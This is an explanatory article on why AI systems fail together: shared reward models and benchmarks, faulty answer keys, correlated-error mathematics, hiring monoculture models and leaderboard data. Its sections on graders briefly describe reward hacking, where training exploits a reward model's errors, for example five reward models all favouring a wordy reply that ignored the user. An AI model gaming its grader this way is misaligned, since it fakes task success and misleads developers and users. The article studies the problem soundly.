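# Correlated behaviour in AI systems from shared reward models and benchmarks

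## What it means for AI systems to fail or succeed together

AI systems show correlated behaviour when they give the same right answers, or make the same mistakes, more often than we would expect from their individual accuracy. People ask one language model to check another's work, they let several models vote on an answer, and different employers may screen the same job applicants with different models. These arrangements work better if the models make different mistakes. But the companies that build the models often train them against similar reward models (automatic scorers of output) and compare them on the same benchmarks (public tests). Some of the agreement may come from these shared scorers and tests, and some from the tasks themselves, since some questions are difficult for all models.

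When models from several companies all miss the same question, the fault may lie with the models, the question or the answer key. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 multiple-choice medical exam questions to twelve language models, two from each of six providers. All twelve answered 1,448 questions correctly, and all twelve missed 107. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. For example, all twelve answered "no" when asked whether the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of outcome in stroke patients, although the answer in the key is "yes".

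Some of this convergence would happen by chance. Of the 107 questions, 42 allow only "yes", "no" or "maybe", which leaves two wrong answers. Twelve random picks between two wrong answers would put eight or more on the same one about 39% of the time. With three wrong answers, the figure is about 6%. Across all 107 questions, random picks would produce that much agreement on roughly 20, far fewer than the 94 observed.

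Nananukul and Kejriwal used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the answer keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It faulted the keys for only 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with one another. This suggests that the errors are in the keys, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the auditor is also a language model and no clinician judged these questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal warn that models trained on overlapping web data can share a mistake, and an auditor with the same mistake would agree with the models.

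### Benchmarks, reward models and graders

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. The score may come from an answer key, a program that tests whether code runs correctly, or a language model acting as judge. The word "grader" covers all of these, as well as reward models.

Developers turn to a reward model where no answer key exists, for instance to score how helpful a reply is. It is a model trained on human or AI preferences to score outputs. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual recipe. The training data consist of a prompt *x* and two replies, of which a rater preferred one (*y⁺*) to the other (*y⁻*). The reward model gives each reply a number *r*, and the gap between the two numbers yields a predicted probability that the rater would prefer *y⁺*:

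P(*y⁺* preferred to *y⁻*) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y⁺*) − *r*(*x*, *y⁻*) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The resulting score is a prediction of what raters prefer, so if the raters favoured long replies, long replies will tend to score well.

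Developers can then use the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers can also use the scores without changing the language model, through best-of-*n* selection. The model writes *n* replies to the same prompt, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

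Preference optimisation is the broader term for training a model to favour outputs that people or a grader preferred. It does not require a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. The title of the paper on this method, cited in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls the language model "secretly a reward model". The model can still learn errors in the preferences.

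All of these methods favour whatever the grader overrates. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task well. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because on some outputs all five erred in the same direction. In one case, all five gave a good score to a wordy reply that failed to respond to the user.

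### Four sources of agreement

Two systems can agree simply because both are right. If each answers 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of them. For this reason, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair had missed and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

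Difficulty is a less obvious source. If two systems both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will agree more often than their average accuracies predict, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out, and this needs no dependence between them at all. Any claim that systems agree "too much" therefore rests on a null model, the statistical baseline for how much agreement to expect from systems with no special dependence on one another. A baseline built only from accuracies counts the effect of difficulty as excess agreement. One that includes difficulty has a problem of its own, since researchers usually have to infer which questions are hard from the failures of the same systems they are studying. (The re-analyses that try to separate the two come later.)

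Models can all fail a question because the question itself is flawed. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of questions from professional finance exams, contains 188 questions that all seventeen tested models missed, and 141 of these lacked context needed to answer them. Missing context explains the shared failures, but it explains less well why all seventeen models picked the same wrong option on 41 of the 188, since blind guesses would scatter. That agreement could come from a plausible wrong option, which is a property of the question, even if the models' common training makes them more likely to choose it.

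Systems may also share data or ancestry. Kim and colleagues found that models choose the same wrong answers more often when they come from the same company, share a base architecture or are similar in size. Liu (2026) measured the pairwise correlation of errors in *LLMs as a Jury*, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that two systems always err together. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between different models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Changing the developer therefore removes surprisingly little of the correlation. Most of the remaining correlation must come from something that affects models from different companies, which could be common training text, the difficulty of the questions or the grader.

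The last source is a shared grader, whose effects can be hard to tell from shared habits in individual cases. Liu inspected the six questions, out of 198 in the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA, on which four models from different families all gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two were marking artefacts. In one of these, the models gave the right pH values in a full phrase, but the grader expected bare numbers. Liu counts the other four as real shared errors. In one of those, however, all four models answered 1900 kilojoules per mole where the key has 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which Liu describes as the same quantity in different units. This can be read as a convention the models share, or as a sign that the question should have named its unit.

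### The two roles of a shared grader

A grader can change the systems, and it can change what observers see of them.

A reward model or benchmark changes AI systems when developers train or select on its scores. If two companies train with the same reward model, or with two that have the same blind spot, both will push their systems towards whatever those scores overrate, even if the companies have no contact. Selection has the same effect without training, because a developer who keeps the version with the best benchmark score also keeps whatever the benchmark wrongly rewards. Land and Bikel (2026) write in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that benchmark builders often copy questions from older benchmarks, errors included, so two benchmarks with different names may have the same wrong answers.

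Grading errors can give an observer the wrong view of whether systems failed or succeeded, even when the systems themselves have not changed. The error may be trivial. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a key with "4.00" and a grader that accepts only "4". *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6*P*/18.

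Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent failures by one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, on six physics benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions the model had failed on every attempt. They traced 194 of the failures to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the marking, and 19 to the model. Faulty questions and marking can greatly affect comparisons between companies' models. On PRISM-Physics, leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at first scored between 7.5% and 13%, so any two of them had to be marked wrong together on at least three quarters of the questions. The team then excluded 26 faulty questions out of 100 and replaced the marking program with a language-model judge. On the remaining 74 questions, the three models scored between 85% and 95%.

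Corrections elsewhere have been smaller. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, and the scores of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points on average (30 to 40 points on the items with faulty problems or answers). *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) still found real failures on cleaned benchmarks, including a style of question that some models often got wrong and others answered without trouble.

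A grader can also hide shared failures. When a language model used as a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models in this way.

Questions with a wrong answer key offer one way to tell whether a shared grader affects only the observer's view of AI systems or also shapes the systems themselves. If it affects only the observer's view, good systems will answer correctly and be marked wrong together. If developers trained or selected their systems using the grader, the systems may instead give the key's wrong answer and be marked right together. Land and Bikel looked for this second pattern in six reward models. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the label on 78% of the items they had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for its peers. Without its training data,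 they could not tell whether it had seen the benchmark items, had been tuned too closely to the benchmark, or merely followed a similar labelling habit. The other five models showed no general tendency to match the wrong labels.

### A worked example

If two systems each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of questions.

Now suppose the questions differ in difficulty. Three quarters are easy, and each system gets 95% of those right. One quarter are hard, and each gets 35% of those right. Average accuracy is still 80%. Within each group the errors remain independent, so both systems miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the easy questions and 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of the hard ones. Weighting these rates by group size gives a joint failure rate of 10.75% across all questions.

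In the final case, 5% of the questions, spread evenly over easy and hard, have a wrong answer key that neither system ever matches. Both systems lose the mark on all of these and on 10.75% of the other 95%, which is about 15.2% of all questions.

| Assumption | Each system marked wrong | Both marked wrong | Correlation of errors | Twelve such systems all marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 4% | 0 | practically never |
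| Easy and hard questions | 20% | 10.75% | 0.42 | 0.14% |
| The same, with 5% wrong keys | 24% | 15.2% | 0.52 | 5.1% |

An observer who knew only the final scores would expect both systems to fail on 0.24 × 0.24, or about 5.8%, of questions, but they fail together more than two and a half times as often. Neither system influenced the other at any step, though the observer might naturally suspect common training data or copying. The correlation of 0.47 that Liu measured between model families lies between the two values in the table. Because the example's numbers are invented, they show only that a correlation of that size can arise without any link between the systems, not what caused Liu's figure.

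Difficulty explains most of the shared failures for a pair of systems, but almost none for the twelve systems in the last column. Even on a hard question, one of the twelve will usually succeed, while a wrong answer key makes all of them fail. If real benchmarks resemble the example, many of the questions that every system misses should have grading faults. Land and Bikel found 27 items that every generative model in their panel of more than a hundred had missed. They inspected each by hand and judged all 27 either mislabelled or without a single best answer. The sample is lopsided, since 15 of the items came from one subset of one benchmark, where the reply marked as better was nearly always a one-sentence summary and the other was a much fuller answer. Grading faults would also account for a smaller share of the questions that every system misses if a benchmark held correctly keyed questions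 that no current system can solve.

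## Theory: how errors combine when systems share a grader

In the worked example, a few wrong answer keys raised the correlation between two systems' errors only modestly, but they multiplied the share of questions that all twelve systems missed. Fairly simple mathematics, most of it older than language models, explains how that share can rise so much when the correlation rises so little. It also gives a rough estimate of how many independent systems a correlated group is equivalent to.

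### Averaging correlated errors

The arithmetic is cleanest for numerical estimates. Suppose *N* systems each estimate the same quantity, such as the probability of an event, and a user takes the average. Each system's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, which makes their covariance ρσ². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are *N* variances and *N*(*N*−1) covariances (counting each pair in both orders), and averaging divides the total by *N*²:

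Var(average) = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N*−1)ρσ²] / *N*² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/*N*]

As *N* grows, the term (1−ρ)/*N* goes to zero and the term ρ does not change. For positive ρ, each error behaves like the sum of a part common to all systems, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging cancels only the private parts. A fixed bias does not affect the variance, but averaging does not remove it either. If every system overestimates by 5 points on every question, the average is also 5 points too high.

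With independent errors, the average of *N* systems would have variance σ²/*N*. The effective number of systems, N_eff, is the number of independent systems whose average would be as precise as that of the correlated group. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the variance above gives:

N_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N*−1)ρ)

However large *N* becomes, N_eff never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 3 systems | 10 systems | 100 systems | Upper limit |
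|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The third row uses the correlation Liu found between models from different families. The last row is close to what Begin, Gho and colleagues measured among ten copies of one model trading in a simulated market (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, 2026). They treat N_eff as a proxy because a market weights traders by their money instead of taking a plain average.

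Questions with a single right answer usually call for a vote, which has a different error floor. A common model gives each system a hidden score on each question, the sum of a part shared by all systems and a private part, both normally distributed. A system answers correctly when its score is above zero. In a very large group the private parts cancel, so the majority is wrong whenever the shared part is low enough. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the error rate of such a vote as Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1−*p*)/√ρ), where *p* is the error rate of each system, ρ is the correlation of the hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each system errs on 20% of questions and the hidden scores correlate at 0.7, a vote among an unlimited number of systems still errs on about 16%.

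The ρ in that formula is the correlation of the hidden scores, which is higher than that of the right-or-wrong marks. On one set of mathematics problems, Chen obtained 0.78 for the hidden scores and 0.53 for the marks. An earlier version of the analysis used the lower number and therefore exaggerated the unexplained joint failures more than tenfold.

### Why ρ does not fix the all-wrong rate

N_eff depends only on how errors correlate between pairs of systems. These pairwise correlations are not enough to determine the all-wrong rate β, which is the share of questions that every system misses.

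Take three systems, each wrong on half of all questions, and let the errors of the first two be independent. There are several ways to add the third so that no pair has any correlation:

| When the third system errs | All three wrong (β) | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of the others errs (exclusive-or) | 0 | 75% |
| Independently of both | 1/8 | 50% |
| When both or neither of the others err (the complement) | 1/4 | 25% |

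In the exclusive-or case, there are four equally likely outcomes. Either no system errs, or one of the three possible pairs does. The third system errs on half the questions and errs together with the first on a quarter of all questions, as it would if the two were independent. The same is true of the third and the second. But when the first two both err, the third never does. If we take the complement, the third always errs when the other two do. Every pairwise statistic is the same in all three rows, and N_eff is 3 throughout.

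Chen uses the two extreme cases to prove that no function of pairwise correlations can determine β, and presents this as a special case of a classical fact about probability. In the table, the group whose systems never all fail on the same question has the worst majority vote, because its errors always occur in pairs. Which row a user would prefer depends on how the user combines the answers. A perfect router, a program that sends each question to a system that will get it right if there is one, would score 100% in the first row and 75% in the last. In general, no method that outputs one of the systems' own answers can be right more often than 1−β.

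A common shock, in which all systems fail together on some questions and independently on the rest, is a more plausible pattern for real systems than an exclusive-or. Wrong answer keys have this effect. If they make every system lose the mark on 5% of questions, and each system errs independently 20% of the time on the others, then each fails on 24% of all questions, and the marks of any two systems have a correlation of only 0.17. For twelve systems, β is 5%, nearly all of it from the wrong keys. The hidden-score model, fitted to the same error rate and the same rate of joint failure in pairs, would predict a β of about 0.13%.

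Chen proves that this gap grows without limit as systems join the group, because the true β approaches the size of the shock while the hidden-score prediction goes to zero. Real groups of models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict, a little over twice as often in Chen's largest measurement. This is consistent with a common shock, but the shock could equally be a faulty question or a problem too hard for every current model.

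### Independent programmers who fail together

Software engineers had a practical reason to ask where ρ comes from. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating, all the versions run side by side, and a voter adopts the majority output. Redundant hardware works the same way and assumes that components wear out independently. Engineers hoped that separately written programs would also fail independently.

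Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally will not. For each possible input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Draw two programmers at random, with no contact between them. On a particular input, the chance that both programs fail is θ(*x*)². Averaged over inputs, it is the mean of θ², whereas independence would require the square of the mean of θ. The difference between the two is, by definition, the variance of θ:

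P(both fail) − P(one fails)² = mean(θ²) − mean(θ)² = Var(θ)

The variance of θ is zero only if θ is constant, meaning that every input is equally hard. Only then do two independently written programs fail independently, on average over the choice of programmers. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each show tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

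The correlation ρ is the variance of θ divided by *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the average failure rate. In the worked example, a quarter of the questions had θ = 0.65 and the rest had θ = 0.05. The variance is 0.0675 and *p*(1−*p*) is 0.16, so ρ is 0.42, as in that example's table. For *N* systems, β is the mean of θᴺ. The correlation cannot determine β because it depends only on the mean of θ and the mean of θ², while β for a large group depends almost wholly on the few inputs where θ is near 1.

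The practical consequences can be large even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case in which a typical program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no more than a tenth of programmers fail on any one input. A designer who assumed independent failures would use five versions to get the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but would actually need seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee also found cases where redundancy hurts. If 60% of programmers fail on some class of inputs, a single program gets those inputs right 40% of the time, but a majority vote among many programs almost never does. These distributions of difficulty were all hypothetical, since nobody had measured one.

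Knight and Leveson supplied data in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. A common set would have caught and missed the same faults in every program, so Knight and Leveson used different sets to remove one kind of shared grader from the development stage.

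They then ran a million random tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on fewer than 130 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

The measuring stage did have a shared grader, a twenty-eighth "gold" program whose output counted as correct. An error in the gold program alone would have looked like a joint failure of all the others. This explanation is hard to believe, because six programs agreed with the gold program on every test and would all have needed to have the same error.

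About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and some joint failures involved programs from both universities. Some programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also qualifies. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unreliable at limited precision. Programs that shared a fault did not always fail together. The cosine fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same test only eight times.

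Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. They also consider that testing may catch unusual faults more easily, leaving the common ones in place. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that similar courses taught the students similar mistakes. The experiment used only one small problem and student programmers, but it shows that avoiding contact during development is not enough to make failures independent, even with separate acceptance tests.

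### What a shared grader adds

A grader enters the picture by changing which outputs developers keep. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Every candidate reply has a quality *Q* and an irrelevant feature *F*, for example wordiness. Both are independent standard normal variables, so they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader's reward is:

*R* = *Q* + 0.5*F*

A developer uses best-of-*n* selection with 16 replies per prompt. The best of 16 standard normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The variance of the reward *R* is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118 and the winning reward averages 1.77 × 1.118 ≈ 1.97. Each unit of reward corresponds on average to 1/1.25 = 0.8 units of quality and 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 units of wordiness, before wordiness is weighted by 0.5. The selected reply is about 1.58 standard deviations better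 than average and 0.79 standard deviations wordier.

Any developer who uses this grader gets the same shift. If another developer's grader has the opposite error, *R* = *Q* − 0.5*F*, that developer gains just as much quality, but wordiness falls by 0.79. Averaging the two graders would cancel the error, which would not happen if both had the same error. Choosing from more candidates makes both effects larger. With 64 candidates, the first grader raises quality by about 2.10 and wordiness by about 1.05.

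A uniform shift towards wordiness makes all replies more alike, but it correlates failures only if it does harm on some prompts and not on others. Suppose that on one prompt in ten the user needs a short answer, and a reply fails if its wordiness is more than one standard deviation above average. On the other prompts, wordiness is harmless. Without selection, about 16% of replies to the short-answer prompts fail. Selection with the shared grader raises this to about 41%, while selection with the opposite grader lowers it to about 3%. If two developers both use the shared grader, the correlation between their failures across all prompts rises from about 0.15 to nearly 0.4.

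In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the shared grader has raised θ on certain inputs. An observer who sees two systems fail on the same tenth of prompts cannot tell from the failures alone whether those prompts are hard for any system or became hard because both developers selected with the same grader. The formula for the correlation is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, one has to change the grader and check whether the systems still fail on the same prompts.

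If training against a shared grader causes common failures, a natural remedy is to train again and hope that the new system fails on different inputs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this works for several models trained on a single dataset. Training normally involves chance, such as the random order of the examples. If a model errs on an input because of an unlucky run, repeated runs will disagree, and the probability that all of them fail can drop quickly, but rerunning barely helps if the error comes from the data.

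Their example of the second case is a small group that the training data miss by chance. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a dataset of 100 people has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of its members, and every model trained on that dataset may then reject the group's qualified members. If five models were each trained on a separate dataset of that size, all five datasets would miss the group only 0.7% of the time. A single shared dataset would need about 460 people to reduce the risk to 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method avoids this need for more data.

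They analyse classifiers rather than reward models, but a reward model also learns from a finite set of preferences. If the preference data lack some kind of good reply, training ten systems against the resulting reward model is more like training ten times on one dataset than training once on each of ten datasets.

### When a better shared algorithm lowers the total

So far, we have treated sharing as a drawback that someone might accept in return for accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that individually sensible choices can lead to a worse outcome overall. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate still available on its own ranking. A firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's,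 or with an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

The argument begins with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. If the first firm has hired using the algorithm, the second does better with its own human evaluator. If the two rankings agree on the best candidate, the second firm's choice of method makes no difference on average. If they disagree, the human's favourite is still available and is worth more on average than the algorithm's second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume this last property and show that it holds for natural models of ranking error.

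As the algorithm gradually improves, its gain in accuracy eventually offsets the loss of independence exactly, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two methods. Both firms would still do better at this point if both used human evaluators. This relies on a second assumption, that a less accurate rival more often leaves a good candidate behind. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, although both would gain if both returned to human evaluators.

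To see the size of the effect, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. For each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order, its probability is multiplied by 0.5 for the humans and 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm therefore puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a human.

| Choice of method | Expected value per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|
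| Both use humans | 62.1 each | 124.1 |
| One uses the algorithm | 63.8 (algorithm), 61.4 (human) | 125.3 |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.8 each | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and end up worse off than when they started. The loss is under half a percent, and an algorithm that outperformed the humans by more would remove it. The firms do best in total when one uses the algorithm and the other uses humans.

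In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that when every firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, total welfare is at least half of the best achievable (Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the original model). The result holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. It requires that, for any two candidates, each source is more likely to rank them correctly than incorrectly. The usual kinds of random noise meet this condition, but systematic bias can violate it, which weakens the guarantee or, if the bias is severe enough, removes it. For example, a grader that always prefers a wordy bad reply to a short good one violates the condition for that pair.

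The hiring model also differs from a shared grader in that firms compete for the same candidates, only one firm can hire each, and firms follow their rankings mechanically. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically if firms use a common ranking strategically, taking into account that their rivals see it too. Two developers who select replies with the same reward model do not compete for the same reply, so neither has to settle for a second choice.

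Private and collective interests can still diverge in another way. Suppose two developers' systems would each have a 10% error rate with independent graders, or 9% with a shared grader that makes them err on the same questions. Each developer prefers 9%. But the systems would then fail together on 9% of questions, up from 1%, which is worse for a user who consults both as a check.

### The defence of monoculture

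In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the common objections to monoculture either fail or have some force but are not decisive. They focus on hiring, and several of their arguments depend on how hiring works.

The best-known objection to employers all using the same algorithm is that it shuts anyone it underrates out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs is fixed and nobody takes two, so the same number of people end up without work whether employers use one algorithm or many. Using many algorithms does not protect an individual from exclusion either, because a candidate whom they all rank second can remain jobless if each ranks a different person first.

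This can be disputed even within hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications by 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. The paper worked out how each applicant would have fared at every position, and found that people would need to apply widely to be sure that a human considered them. Hedden and Raghavan reply to this kind of concern that being considered is usually of little value without getting the job.

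The defence mostly fails for a shared grader because there is no fixed number of places. A benchmark can mark any number of answers wrong, and a developer whose reward model rejects a good kind of reply doesn't have to accept it because another developer has filled a quota. Hedden and Raghavan concede the point for cases without scarcity. They note that if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, a person would have better chances with many algorithms than with one, and they give film awards as a case where strict monoculture would exclude more people. If three graders each wrongly reject 10% of good answers and their errors are independent, all three will reject one good answer in a thousand. If they are the same grader, that rises to one in ten. The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, so the harm comes from concentrating them on the same answers, and it matters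 most where a single acceptance would have been enough.

Another worry is that people have more reason to game a shared algorithm, because a trick that fools it works everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan respond that people can also game a single firm among many, and that a monoculture could use an ensemble of algorithms, which is harder to fool because a trick that works on one member has little effect on the average. In reinforcement learning, gaming can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever raises the score. An ensemble helps to the extent that its members' errors differ. If the graders' errors have correlation ρ, the variance floor applies to them just as it does to the systems they grade. For example, the five reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues sometimes all overrated the same bad reply.

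Hedden and Raghavan also rely mainly on ensembles to answer the "wisdom of crowds" objection, that many independent judges know more than one. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, in which firms could see each candidate's true value only through random noise. A single shared estimate performed worst, and separate estimates for each firm did better. A shared estimate formed by averaging the separate ones did best, since every hiring decision then used all the information. They admit that building such an ensemble may be impractical, because it would require collecting all the separate judgements first.

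Another part of their answer does carry over to AI systems. The alternative to monoculture is never a set of fully independent judges, because human recruiters share prejudices about accents and looks, and algorithms learn from overlapping data. Likewise, replacing a shared reward model with several would not make AI systems fully independent. If this reduced the correlation between systems from 0.7 to 0.5, the upper limit on N_eff would rise from 1.4 to 2, still far below the 10 that ten independent systems would give.

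Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration perhaps the most compelling. They model it with people who choose in turn between two options of unknown value, each picking the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, an unlucky start can make the whole population abandon the better option, but if separate groups keep their own records, some group will probably stick with it. They prove that, over a long enough period, the divided population identifies the better option more often. They qualify this conclusion in practice because platforms deliberately try uncertain options, some users ignore recommendations, and firms that lose their first choice in hiring have to try someone else.

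A shared grader lacks that last safeguard, because any number of developers can drop the same approach at once. Its errors are also harder to correct than those in the setting they model, where each trial of an option gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of its value, so more trials eventually correct a bad start. When a benchmark systematically underrates an approach, more trials scored by the same benchmark only reproduce the low score. Correcting it requires outside evidence, from a different grader or from users. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to supply this evidence, because a firm that finds good candidates whom others overlook gains an advantage. A developer who finds a flaw in a popular benchmark has a similar opportunity, but only if customers can recognise the better system without relying on the benchmark score.

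## Leaderboard data: how often different models are wrong on the same questions

Public leaderboards often keep each model's answer to each question, so researchers can check how often models get the same questions wrong. Before studying language models, researchers made similar comparisons between commercial systems for analysing text, images and speech. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine such systems, which all failed or all succeeded on the same cases more often than a baseline predicted. When one company improved its system, it mostly helped people whom competitors' systems already served well.

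Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and in six of those seven cases the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

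Kim and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. They also took the answers of 71 models from 15 companies to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford University.

When two models both missed a question on HELM, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM chose the same wrong option more often than random picks would.

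Random picks are a weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of mistaken answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two models with nothing else in common would then agree on 0.70² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the questions they both miss, which isn't far below the HELM figure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others.

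A few pairs of models agree far more often than tempting wrong options could explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, and they both missed about 22% of the benchmark. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two models. Agreement that high suggests an undisclosed connection or a mistake in the data, and the leaderboard is not enough to tell which.

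Kim and colleagues ran a regression to see which characteristics go with high agreement. It estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The table gives each effect as a change in agreement, in percentage points.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Gap in size larger by one standard deviation | −2.2 | no data |
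| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +1.3 to +1.4 | +5.4 to +5.5 |
| Both models more accurate by one standard deviation | +5.0 | +13.6 |

These characteristics explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face, while company and accuracy alone explain 61% on HELM. The estimates are probably less precise than the published standard errors suggest, because the regression's observations are 60,726 pairs of models and each model appears in 348 of them.

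Sharing a company or architecture explains little of the overall agreement between models. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy that share neither still choose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with 42% for all pairs.

The effect of accuracy is more worrying because it suggests that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, though wrong answer keys can produce the same pattern. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and two models err independently, choosing a wrong option at random when they do. If each model errs 40% of the time, they give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each errs only 10% of the time, that rises to about 73%, and most of the "errors" they share are correct answers marked wrong. How much of the actual trend this explains depends on how many keys are wrong, and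 the regression has no variable for that.

### Similarity and capability

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that also uses each model's confidence. Suppose one model gives an option probability *p*₁ and another gives it *p*₂. If each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, both would choose that option with probability *p*₁*p*₂. Summing this product over the options and averaging over the questions gives the observed agreement, *c*_obs.

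The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is what two independent models would reach if they put the same average probability on the correct option and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. Goel and colleagues call their measure Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

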